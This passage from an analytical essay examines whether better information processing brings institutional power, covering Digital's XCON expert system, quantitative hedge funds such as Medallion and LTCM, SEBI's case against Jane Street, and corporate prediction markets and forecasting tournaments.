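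R1 took over most of the technical editors' routine work, which looks more like displacement if the editors count as the incumbent. Bobrow and colleagues say the editors became more productive and enjoyed their jobs more because they could concentrate on the interesting orders. That may be true, but their account does not include the editors' own view, and a company that spends fewer hours checking each order will eventually need fewer people to check the same number of orders. Either way, authority over the orders stayed with Digital's managers.

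Digital could also have neutralised R1. According to Bobrow and colleagues, managers nearly cancelled it three times because people had taken the word "expert" to mean that the program would not make mistakes. McDermott thought it survived partly because it had made no enemies. If even a few people had decided the project was a serious error, he wrote, it would have stopped. Its supporters worked hard to keep expectations low, and few people were involved early on, so few saw it fail.

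### The personal computer

XCON did nothing to protect Digital from ruin when desktop machines displaced the shared minicomputers that brought in most of its money. Digital's *Engineering Strategy Review* (1982) had predicted that linked personal computers could replace the minicomputers that departments shared, much as minicomputers had offered an alternative to mainframes. By October 1989, an internal draft, *A Case Study of the Failure of Digital's Workstation Vision* (Elmore, Steciow and colleagues, 1989), was warning that the company had little time left to fix its position in desktop machines for engineers.

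XCON was good at a part of the business that was not in trouble. In one of Digital's management memos, collected by Richard Seltzer and dating from a period of reorganisation, a speaker says, "Our cost problems are not in manufacturing products or engineering them." The speaker attributed them to well-meaning people doing things that customers would not pay for. XCON may even have made it easier for Digital to keep selling computers that needed so much configuring, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced the strategy. A company that sells a few standard models of personal computer has much less use for XCON's 6,200 rules. Compaq, which had made its name in personal computers, bought Digital in 1998.

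### What happened to the other expert systems

XCON's success encouraged many other companies to try expert systems. The boom was already ending in 1988, when *The Rise of the Expert Company*, a Los Angeles Times review of an enthusiastic book on the subject, agreed that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked.

The makers of specialised hardware were the first to suffer. Most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so companies such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed for it. Around 1987 their market collapsed because cheaper general-purpose workstations had become fast enough to run the same programs. Digital had never depended on Lisp machines to run XCON. In 1980 XCON needed about 15 minutes of computing on a VAX to process an order. The solution was to rewrite the underlying rule software in a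 faster language, which McDermott expected to cut the time to a minute and a half.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced by telephone many of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. About a third were still thriving. Companies had abandoned most of the others, or let them fall into disuse, between 1987 and 1992. Forecasters had expected the market for expert systems to reach $4 billion, but it reached about a tenth of that.

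The abandoned systems had mostly worked, and Gill found that technical or economic failure did not explain why they were so short-lived. Users had not accepted them, the developers had left, nobody had managed the change from building the system to maintaining it, or the company had moved on to other priorities. MYCIN had some of the same problems at Stanford. At Digital, the team of 12 handled maintenance, but a smaller company that relied on one programmer to maintain a few hundred rules would have been in trouble when that programmer left.

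There are reasons to discount this finding a little. People who remember a project fondly tend to blame its management rather than the program. The catalogue also omitted systems that failed too early to be listed, so the true survival rate was probably lower than a third. But plenty of ordinary business software doesn't last five years either. It is also debatable whether a program that cannot survive the loss of its author, or needs half its rules changed every year, has a management problem or a technical one.

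By the end of the 1980s most AI researchers had moved on to other methods, according to Harmon (2017), in *On the Path to Cognitive Computing*. Businesses kept using the rules under a different name. The core of an expert system is what programmers now call a rules engine, as Software Memories' *AI memories* points out, and companies use such engines for jobs like checking insurance claims and loan applications. *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations, found little use of expert systems, and often only in routine roles. They did better in product configuration, the work XCON was built for. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, traces a path from XCON to mainstream configuration software and to tools that let customers put together their own version of a product.

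## Quantitative hedge funds

Digital's managers could have cancelled XCON, and Stanford's doctors were free to ignore MYCIN, but a trader who thinks a share is too cheap can buy it without persuading anybody. Jensen and Meckling argued that in a market, decision rights tend to move to the people with the relevant knowledge. If they were right, a superior information processor should gain power more easily in finance than in a planning ministry or a hospital.

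A hedge fund is a private investment fund for institutions and rich people, with few restrictions on borrowing or on betting that prices will fall. The managers of a quantitative fund use statistical models to choose most of its trades. A few of these funds have made extraordinary profits for decades, but banks, large asset managers and regulators still run the financial system.

### Many small bets

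Robert Mercer, a computer scientist who later helped run the quantitative firm Renaissance Technologies, once told a friend that the firm was right on only 50.75% of its trades. The remark appears in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), a history of the firm by Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman.

Suppose each trade wins or loses $1 with those odds, for an average profit of 1.5 cents. After 100 trades, the fund has about a 40% chance of having lost money. After 10,000 trades the chance is about 7%, and after 100,000 it is roughly one in a million. This assumes that the trades are independent. If one event can make thousands of them lose together, the fund has made far fewer separate bets than its managers think.

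Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, use a simple strategy from the academic literature to study how such funds behave. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before. It also sells short the ones that did better, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, in the hope that the price has dropped. The amount for each share is

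−(*R* − *M*) / *N*,

where *R* is the share's return the day before, *M* is the average return of all the shares and *N* is the number of shares. A negative amount is a short sale.

For example, suppose four shares returned 3%, 1%, −1% and −3%. With $100 on each side, the strategy buys $75 of the worst share and $25 of the next worst, and sells short $75 of the best and $25 of the next best. If the whole market falls 2% the next day, it loses $2 on the shares it owns and gains $2 on the short sales. If the worst share then recovers by 0.4% compared with the others, the strategy makes 30 cents.

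Some of this profit comes from other investors' overreactions. The rest is payment for buying when most people want to sell, a service that dealers on the exchange floor used to provide. A human manager could not keep track of thousands of such positions every day, so the funds that do this depend on computers.

### Medallion

Renaissance's Medallion fund has the best reported long-term record of any hedge fund. James Simons, a mathematician and former code-breaker, founded the firm, and Medallion began trading in 1988. Zuckerman published the fund's yearly returns in his book, and Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, analysed them in a paper that CXO Advisory summarises. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the fund had one losing year after fees.

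| Medallion, 1988–2018 | Before fees | After fees |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly return | 66.1% | 39.2% |
| Losing years | 0 | 1 |
| What $100 would have become | $398.7 million | about $2 million |

The $2 million is a rough estimate based on the average and spread of the yearly returns. According to Institutional Investor, the averages were about the same for the period up to 2021, and the fund charges 4% of assets a year plus 36 to 44% of profits. With a 36% profit share, a 66% return before fees leaves investors with about 40%. The fund has been closed to outside investors since 2005, so most of the people paying these fees to the firm are its employees.

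Renaissance does not publish Medallion's results, so outsiders cannot fully check Zuckerman's figures. Luck is a poor explanation for 31 years without a loss before fees, even though Medallion is the best of many thousands of funds, chosen in hindsight. In Cornell's hypothetical, an investor who knew in advance, every month, whether American shares would beat Treasury bills would have turned $100 into only about $330,000. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that Cornell had read thousands of papers on investment performance and had "never seen anything like it".

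Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, and their results are much more ordinary. The two main ones are the Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF) and the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund (RIDA). The figures below come from Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020), Institutional Investor, and Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*:

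| Period | RIEF | RIDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | +21.5% | +10.7% |
| March 2020 | −17% | −13% |
| 2024 | +22.7% | +15.6% |
| October 2025 | −14.4% | −15.6% |
| January to October 2026 | +12.3% | +22.4% |

Medallion made 25% after fees in 2016, a slow year for it. In 2020, according to press reports, it gained 76% while RIEF lost about 19%. According to Taub (2025), in *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November*, RIEF regained 12.65% in November 2025 and was slightly up for the year. By then it managed just under $20 billion, down from nearly $36 billion at the start of 2020.

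The same firm, with about 300 employees, runs all of these funds, so a shortage of talent can't explain the gap. The outside funds have to invest much more money, and they hold their investments longer.

### Why the best fund stays small

A large purchase pushes the price up before it is complete, so the buyer pays more than the price that made the share look attractive. Traders often estimate this cost with a square-root rule:

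cost (%) = *v* × √(*Q* / *V*),

where *v* is the share's typical daily movement, *Q* is the size of the order and *V* is the value of all trading in the share that day. Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day, $100 million of it changes hands daily, and a model correctly predicts a rise of 0.3%. Ignoring the cost of selling again, the fund's profit depends on the size of its order:

| Order | Cost of moving the price | Gain left | Profit |
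|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | $500 |
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| $2.25 million | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| $4 million | 0.4% | −0.1% | −$4,000 |

The most profitable order is $1 million, however much money the fund has. This is a capacity limit, the scale beyond which an informational advantage yields no additional profit.

A better model raises the limit. If the model could find a share about to rise by 0.6%, the best order would be $4 million and the profit $8,000. Doubling the predicted gain multiplies the profit by eight, so small improvements in forecasting can be worth a lot. But the fund would still have a best size, and rivals would gain eight times as much from finding the same pattern.

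The most predictable shares also tend to be those in which a fund can invest the least money. In 1995, Khandani and Lo's strategy earned 3.57% a day before costs on the smallest tenth of American companies and 0.04% on the largest tenth. The smallest tenth consisted of about 480 companies worth an average of $17 million each, so a fund with $10 billion could have bought all of them outright and still had money left to invest.

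Medallion is usually estimated to hold about $10 billion. It seems to make large payouts each year to stay at a constant size, as The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* notes. A fund held at $10 billion that earns 40% makes $4 billion a year, or $80 billion in 20 years. If the same $10 billion could compound freely at 40%, it would reach

$10 billion × 1.4²⁰ ≈ $8.4 trillion.

After another ten years it would reach $242 trillion, more than all the world's listed shares are worth. The owners can invest the payouts elsewhere, but only at ordinary returns, which would leave them enormously rich but unable to buy the financial system. At 7% a year, twenty annual payments of $4 billion grow to about $164 billion, or 2% of what unrestricted compounding would have produced over the same twenty years.

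Medallion also gains little control over the companies whose shares it trades. Shares carry votes at company meetings, but a fund that holds shares briefly and sells as many short as it buys has little use for those votes.

### Right too early

A fund can also fail because its investors or lenders lose patience before its predictions come true. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Arbitrage means buying something where it is too cheap and selling it, or a close substitute, where it is too expensive. Shleifer and Vishny pointed out that specialists usually do this with money from investors who cannot judge the trades and so judge the specialist by recent returns. Textbook arbitrage, by contrast, requires no capital and involves no risk.

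Suppose a bond is worth $100 but sells for $90, and a fund invests $90 million in a million of them. The price then falls to $80. The opportunity is better than before, since the bond now offers a 25% gain instead of 11%, but the fund has lost $10 million. In a simplified version of Shleifer and Vishny's model, the money it has left, in millions, is

90 − *a* × 10,

where *a* measures how strongly clients react to a loss. If *a* is 1, they leave their money in and the fund has $80 million. If *a* is 3, they withdraw another $20 million. The fund has to sell a quarter of its bonds at $80, which may push the price down further. So the people who best understand that the price is wrong may be selling when they most want to buy.

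Borrowing makes this much more dangerous. If $81 million of the original $90 million came from a bank, the fund is bankrupt when the bond falls to $80, even if the bond later reaches $100.

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed in roughly this way the year after Shleifer and Vishny published their paper. John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, started it in 1994. Two of his partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the 1997 Nobel Prize in economics. Many of its trades bet that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together, such as a newly issued 30-year Treasury bond and a slightly older, cheaper one. The fund made more than 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996.

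By the end of 1997, LTCM's partners could not find enough good trades and returned $2.7 billion to investors. That left $4.7 billion of capital supporting about $125 billion of assets, so a fall of less than 4% in the value of the assets could wipe out the capital. In July 1998 Salomon closed a trading group that held similar positions, and its sales moved prices against LTCM. In August Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and frightened investors paid extra for the safest and most easily sold assets. The price gaps that LTCM expected to close widened, and on 21 August LTCM lost about $550 million.

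According to Roger Lowenstein's *When Genius Failed* (2000), LTCM lost only about $430 million of its more than $4 billion in losses in Russia and other emerging markets. Most of the losses came from trades unrelated to Russia that other, frightened traders also held. On 23 September, 14 banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had brought them together but contributed no money.

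The banks got their money back and had wound LTCM up by early 2000, which suggests that many of its trades were sound for an investor who could wait. But part of the fund's apparent superiority came from a few calm years and heavy borrowing, and a collapse on this scale was almost impossible according to its models. The established banks were able to take over the fund because they had the cash, regardless of who was right about the bonds.

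### Copies and rivals

Banks adopted quantitative trading soon after the specialist funds did, and sometimes before them. Morgan Stanley had a statistical trading group in the 1980s, and the computer scientist David Shaw worked at the bank before starting D. E. Shaw, one of the largest quantitative firms, in 1988. Khandani and Lo describe how ordinary stock-pickers also took up screening software and automated trading as their businesses grew. The asset manager BlackRock gained a big quantitative business when it acquired Barclays Global Investors in 2009.

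Copying is probably one reason why the profits shrank. The average daily return on the strategy of buying yesterday's losers fell year after year, with few interruptions:

| Year | Average daily return, before costs |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% |
| 2000 | 0.44% |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% |

Nobody could have earned the 1995 figure in practice, because it would have meant trading 4,781 stocks every day when trading was expensive. Calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked also contributed to the decline, but Khandani and Lo think competition and the growing amount of money in such strategies were part of the cause. Funds responded by borrowing more to keep their returns up, and many firms ended up holding similar stocks with a lot of debt.

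In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30%. The wider stock market had barely moved when the losses began. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple trading strategy over the same days. It lost 1.2%, 2.8% and 2.9% on 7, 8 and 9 August, then regained 5.9% on 10 August. A fund using this strategy with four dollars long and four dollars short for every dollar of capital would have lost about 27% over the three losing days.

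Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage debt. This hurt every fund with similar holdings, and those funds then sold too. The quick rebound supports this explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the shares had become less valuable. Many managers missed the rebound because they had already cut their positions. Their follow-up paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used records of individual transactions to trace the main wave of selling to the morning of 6 August. It added a second cause, which was that firms that normally stood ready to buy had temporarily withdrawn from the market, starting on 8 August.

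Goldman Sachs's finance chief said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution, not even one such day would be expected in the lifetime of the universe. More likely, the models had treated thousands of trades as separate bets when they all depended on what a few rivals did.

Meanwhile, the investors who gained the most influence over American companies made no forecasts. Index funds buy shares in every company in an index and charge low fees. The three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold roughly a fifth of the shares in big American companies and can vote those shares. Index funds don't face the kind of capacity limit that constrains Medallion, because their method doesn't depend on knowing something other people don't.

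Rival funds also hired people who knew the secrets. Two scientists left Renaissance in the early 2000s for another hedge fund, Millennium Management, and Renaissance sued. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued Millennium and two of its own former traders, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. A hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India. By the time the two firms settled that December, the Indian regulator had read news reports about the strategy.

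### Jane Street in India

Jane Street is not strictly a hedge fund, because it trades its own money, but it makes its profits in a similar way. Fortune (2025) reported that it made $4.3 billion from trading in India in a little over two years. On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred the firm from the market and ordered it to hand over about $570 million in allegedly unlawful gains (*SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, circulated by the National Stock Exchange of India, 2025).

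The main allegation concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. An option on the index gives its buyer the right to profit if the index moves past a certain level. On days when these options expired, the market for them was vastly larger than the market for the shares. On 17 January 2024 it was 353 times as large. SEBI alleged that Jane Street exploited the difference that day in three steps:

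1. From 9:15 to 11:47, it bought about $525 million of bank shares and futures (contracts to buy shares later) in a falling market, which held the index up.
2. In the same hours, it used options to bet that the index would fall. The bet was equivalent to selling about $3.9 billion of the shares, 7.3 times as much as it had bought.
3. From 11:49 until the close, it sold nearly all the shares and futures, and the index fell. The options made about $88 million, far more than it lost on the shares.

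Moving the price costs Medallion money. If SEBI is right, Jane Street made money in India by moving prices in a small market and profiting from the effect in a larger one. In that case, some of its Indian profits came from the size of its trades rather than from better information.

Part of SEBI's evidence is weak. SEBI measured Jane Street's influence by adding up the price changes between consecutive trades. By this measure, Jane Street pushed ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees that morning and everyone else pushed them down by 1,659, although one share cost only about 990 rupees. Almost any determined buyer would get a high score. The trading pattern is more suspicious, since it is hard to see why a firm that expected bank shares to fall would buy $525 million of them. SEBI also says the firm kept taking very large positions after the exchange warned it in February 2025.

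Jane Street denies manipulating the market. Its lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that bank shares rose or fell regardless of the firm's trades, and sometimes rose when it sold (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier inquiries by SEBI and the exchange found no evidence against it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

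The ban was short. On 21 July 2025, SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025) confirmed that the trading restrictions would lapse once the firm had put the money in escrow, which it did. But in October 2026 the firm had still not resumed trading in India and was asking for more of SEBI's records, including the names of the traders on the other side of its deals. SEBI called the amount of data the firm wanted "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that on 21 October the tribunal heard the last arguments about the records and put off its decision. More than 15 months after the order, nobody had ruled on whether the trades were illegal.

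SEBI could stop Jane Street, one of the world's most profitable trading firms, from making money in India because it had the authority to decide who could trade. It did not need to trade better than Jane Street or even win its case. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggested that SEBI could go further, for instance by calculating closing prices over a longer period or making firms keep records of their trading code. The American tax authorities had shown similar power over Renaissance. In 2021, Simons, Mercer and others at the firm agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle a dispute over how they had reported Medallion's profits.

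### What the profits bought

The capacity limit applies to money inside the fund. Owners can take money out and spend it on other things, and some have gained influence that way.

Robert Mercer became co-head of Renaissance and one of the largest donors in American politics. In the 2016 election he and his family gave more than $20 million to Republican causes, supporting first Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump. Mercer also invested in the news site Breitbart and in Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used personal data to target political advertising. Zuckerman writes that Mercer's daughter Rebekah urged Trump to bring in Steve Bannon and Kellyanne Conway, who ran the last months of his campaign.

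This is real influence, though it is impossible to say whether it changed the result. Simons was giving similar sums to the Democrats, so Medallion's profits were funding both sides. Mercer's influence also caused problems at Renaissance. He stepped down as co-head after a Baltimore pension fund withdrew its money from the firm in 2017 and some employees objected to his politics.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is a stronger counterexample. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the quantitative fund High-Flyer, which managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) at its peak in 2021. The firm used machine learning to trade and bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export to China in 2022. In 2023 Liang founded DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a free model that performed nearly as well as the best American models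 on many reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

High-Flyer could never have had that effect by trading. It had complementary resources for a different business, including chips, engineers and money it could spend without having to satisfy outside investors. The capacity limit may encourage such moves, because a fund that cannot reinvest its profits in trading has to put them elsewhere. But DeepSeek did not displace the institutions in High-Flyer's own field. Liang had to succeed again, in an industry where a good product can reach millions of users without moving the price against its maker.

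### Language models at the funds

Language models can turn news and company reports into predictions that once needed an analyst. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, the finance researchers Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang asked models whether headlines were good or bad for a company. GPT-4's answers helped predict how the company's shares would move afterwards, especially for small companies and bad news. But the profits from trading on these predictions fell as more people began using such models. Profits from buying shares that had dropped the day before had also fallen as more people used that strategy, though more slowly.

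Funds have also used models to help find new strategies. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Man Group, a London asset manager, had built a system called AlphaGPT that proposed trading ideas, coded them and tested them on past data. Several dozen of its ideas had passed the firm's review, but a human investment committee still had to approve them. In October 2025 Ken Griffin, the founder of the hedge fund Citadel, said that generative AI made staff more productive but fell short at finding new ways to beat the market. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his verdict may be out of date. A fund that had used AI to find such strategies would also have good reason not to disclose it.

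If rival funds rent the same few models and ask them similar questions, they may end up with the same holdings, as they did in 2007. AI shares fell in October 2026. Hedgeweek reports that many quantitative funds lost only about 1% that month, while funds run by human stock-pickers lost more. RIEF gained 6%.

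## Prediction markets and trained forecasters inside organisations

Trading in a prediction market produces a forecast that everyone can see. Companies such as Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Intel have tried these markets among their own staff, partly to find out what employees know but would rather not tell their managers. The US intelligence agencies ran a market for their analysts and also paid for a contest among outside forecasters. The forecasts were often good, but hardly any organisation has used them to settle a decision.

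### From trades to a probability

The simplest contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract sells for 60 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 75% chance, she expects to make 15 cents on each one. Her buying pushes the price up, and people who think it is too high sell. The price becomes a kind of average of the traders' opinions, weighted by how much they bet, so people read 60 cents as a 60% chance.

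Inside a company, there may be nobody around to take the other side of a trade. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised a formula that lets a computer do it. The computer's price for a "yes" contract, in dollars, is

*e*^(*y*/*b*) / (*e*^(*y*/*b*) + *e*^(*n*/*b*)),

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts it has sold, *e* is about 2.718, and the organiser chooses *b*. Suppose *b* is 100. The price starts at 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 "yes" contracts pays about $28 and raises the price to 62 cents. If she thinks the chance is 62%, she should stop there, because the next contract would cost more than she expects to get back. The computer can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or about $69, which is what the organiser pays for the information. A larger *b* attracts bigger bets and costs more.

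To compare forecasters, researchers mostly use the Brier score. For each possible outcome, they take the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), square it and add up the results. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it happens, the score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18. Lower is better, and the worst possible score is 2. The last column below shows why the score rewards honesty:

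| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |

Some studies count only one of the two squares for a yes-or-no question, which halves every score.

### Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence from inside companies comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), which studies Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. In an earlier draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) identified the unnamed company as Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials. Cowgill had helped start Google's market as an employee, and Zitzewitz had worked briefly at both Google and Ford.

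| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 chosen employees |
| Main subjects | Whether the company would meet its quarterly goals | Weekly sales of six models, appeal of new features | Commodity prices, the economy, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for a few $100 gift certificates | Publicity for the best traders |
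| Average trades per participant | 48 | 10 | 220 |

Of the three, only Ford had official forecasts to compare with the market's. Its experts predicted weekly sales, and the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than theirs. The market's typical error was therefore about 13% smaller, a useful but modest improvement. The sample was small, and if the market and the experts were equally accurate, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

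At Google and Koch, the organisers asked a knowledgeable employee to divide the possible results into equally likely ranges, or to pick a number that the result had an even chance of exceeding. Cowgill and Zitzewitz treated these choices as forecasts, and the markets beat them too. But an employee helping to set up a betting game probably takes less care than one whose forecast determines how many cars to build.

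The markets had some predictable biases. Google's traders were too optimistic about the company's goals, and Ford's were too optimistic about which features would appeal to focus groups. Traders at Google and in Ford's sales markets also overreacted to news. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier paper on the Google market, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price was rising. People who worked on a project, and their friends, also tended to bet on its success, but they made only about a tenth of the trades. Experienced traders profited by betting against these mistakes, and the biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets had disappeared by the end of the period studied.

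Managers paid some attention to the markets. Google showed the prices on its intranet home page. At one company meeting, a senior executive admitted that Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire someone to run an important new project, and that the traders had predicted this. The managers then changed their plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Ford said in 2011 that it had dropped a built-in vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier partly because its traders had a low opinion of them.

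Even so, most of these companies dropped their prediction markets after a few years. *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015) recounts that when the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that corporate prediction markets work well, Hanson replied that it depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them. Google later started a new internal market, according to *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021).

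### A market that never opened

The Policy Analysis Market ended before anyone could find out whether it worked. In 2001 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began funding research on prediction markets. One of the firms it chose, Net Exchange, worked with Hanson and other academics. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* describes a plan for traders to predict quarterly military activity, political stability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They would also be able to bet on combinations, such as how stable Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left.

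In the first simulation, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades over a few days, which Hanson calls a serious failure. A later version with an automated market maker did much better in the laboratory, where six traders set 255 prices in five minutes. The team had $50,000 to subsidise trading, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. It planned to give 100 testers $100 each on 1 September 2003 and to open the market to the public the following January.

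On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked DARPA's futures market project at a press conference. Dorgan repeated the attack in the Senate that day, describing it as part of the two men's campaign against government waste (Dorgan, 2003, *DARPA and the Futures Market*). The next day, newspapers called the market "grotesque" and the Pentagon cancelled it (Meirowitz and Tucker, 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*). The Pentagon had planned to spend $8 million on it through 2005 (Nextgov, 2003, *DOD's misguided bet on the future*).

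*Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (2003), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes the project as a plan to sell futures on assassinations, coups and missile attacks. Hanson says that the senators were wrong to claim that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks, and that nobody from Congress asked the team whether it was true. But the team had made the mistake easy to make, because the project's website had a sample screen in the background that included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. DARPA had also told Congress in May that the wider programme might predict a biological attack on Israel.

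The office that ran the project was also a political liability. Its head, John Poindexter, was notorious for his role in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, and the Senate had already voted to cut off the office's funding because of an unrelated surveillance programme. The project was plainly neutralised, but nobody had shown that the market was better than the Pentagon's analysts at anything.

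### The forecasting tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. It chose five university and industry teams, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*. Each team had to estimate the probabilities of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania, was 35 to 72% more accurate than the other four.

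Good Judgment recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the most accurate 2%, whom it called "superforecasters", into teams. Their advantage mostly persisted, which suggests it was not just luck. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 of them with about 14,000 members of the public on 108 later questions, matching forecasts made on the same day. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.166 and the public 0.259. Combining each group's forecasts narrowed the gap, to 0.146 against 0.195. Karvetski did this work for Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the project. The members of the public had signed up to a website, and few were likely to be experts.

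The project combined forecasts by giving more weight to people with good records, then moving the result towards 0 or 100%, whichever was nearer. The second step makes sense if the forecasters know different things. When several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9).

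### Did they beat the spies by 30%?

Good Judgment is best known for the claim that its forecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. The earliest source seems to be David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages, and attributed this to an unnamed participant in the project. The project's leaders repeated the claim in an academic article in 2017, as did Karvetski in 2021.

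The usual evidence that Good Judgment's forecasters outperformed intelligence analysts is an unpublished 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA programme, and several colleagues. They compared Good Judgment's best method with a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff on a classified network. Over 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014, the average Brier score (lower is better) was about 0.15 for Good Judgment and 0.23 for the market, a difference of 34.7%.

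Ignatius could not have taken his figure from the full results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two senior staff at Good Judgment, later pointed out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They also admitted that the company's website had described the comparison imprecisely. Good Judgment's side combined superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

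The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The research consultancy Arb published a sceptical review of the evidence, by technicalities, Yagudin and Arb (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, which makes three points about this:

- When Good Judgment's volunteers used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts in theirs.
- A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.
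- Goldstein's team chose Good Judgment's best method after seeing the results, although several other methods were within 2% of it.

Much of the 34.7% therefore probably came from the formula for combining forecasts. If the agencies had applied the same formula to their analysts' forecasts, the gap might have been much smaller. Nobody knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields. Christian Ruhl noted in a comment on the review that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble.

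Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer a partial answer. A year later, Good Judgment ran a prediction market only for superforecasters, and it was about as accurate as the winning formula. If the formula had beaten the analysts the year before, the superforecasters might have beaten them too, but the two comparisons come from different years and different questions.

It is still impressive that volunteers without security clearances, when their forecasts were combined well, predicted events better than a thinly traded market of professionals who could read secret reports. The comparison was between groups, not between individuals as popular accounts describe it.

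The analysts' market seemed to be more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and put the same questions to the market. The reports used phrases like "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.302, and those estimated from the reports differed by 0.416.

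Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, found a problem in the same data. The five readers had given their own forecasts before reading the reports, and these were about as accurate as the market's (0.194 against 0.188, on the halved Brier scale). After they read the reports, their own forecasts were slightly more accurate than the market's, though the difference could be chance. Their estimates of what the reports meant tended to follow what they already believed, so part of the reports' apparent inaccuracy may have come from turning vague words into numbers.

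Other evidence is more favourable to analysts. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts from intelligence reports and found them very well calibrated, meaning events rated 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. If anything, the analysts were underconfident.

### Do managers want to know?

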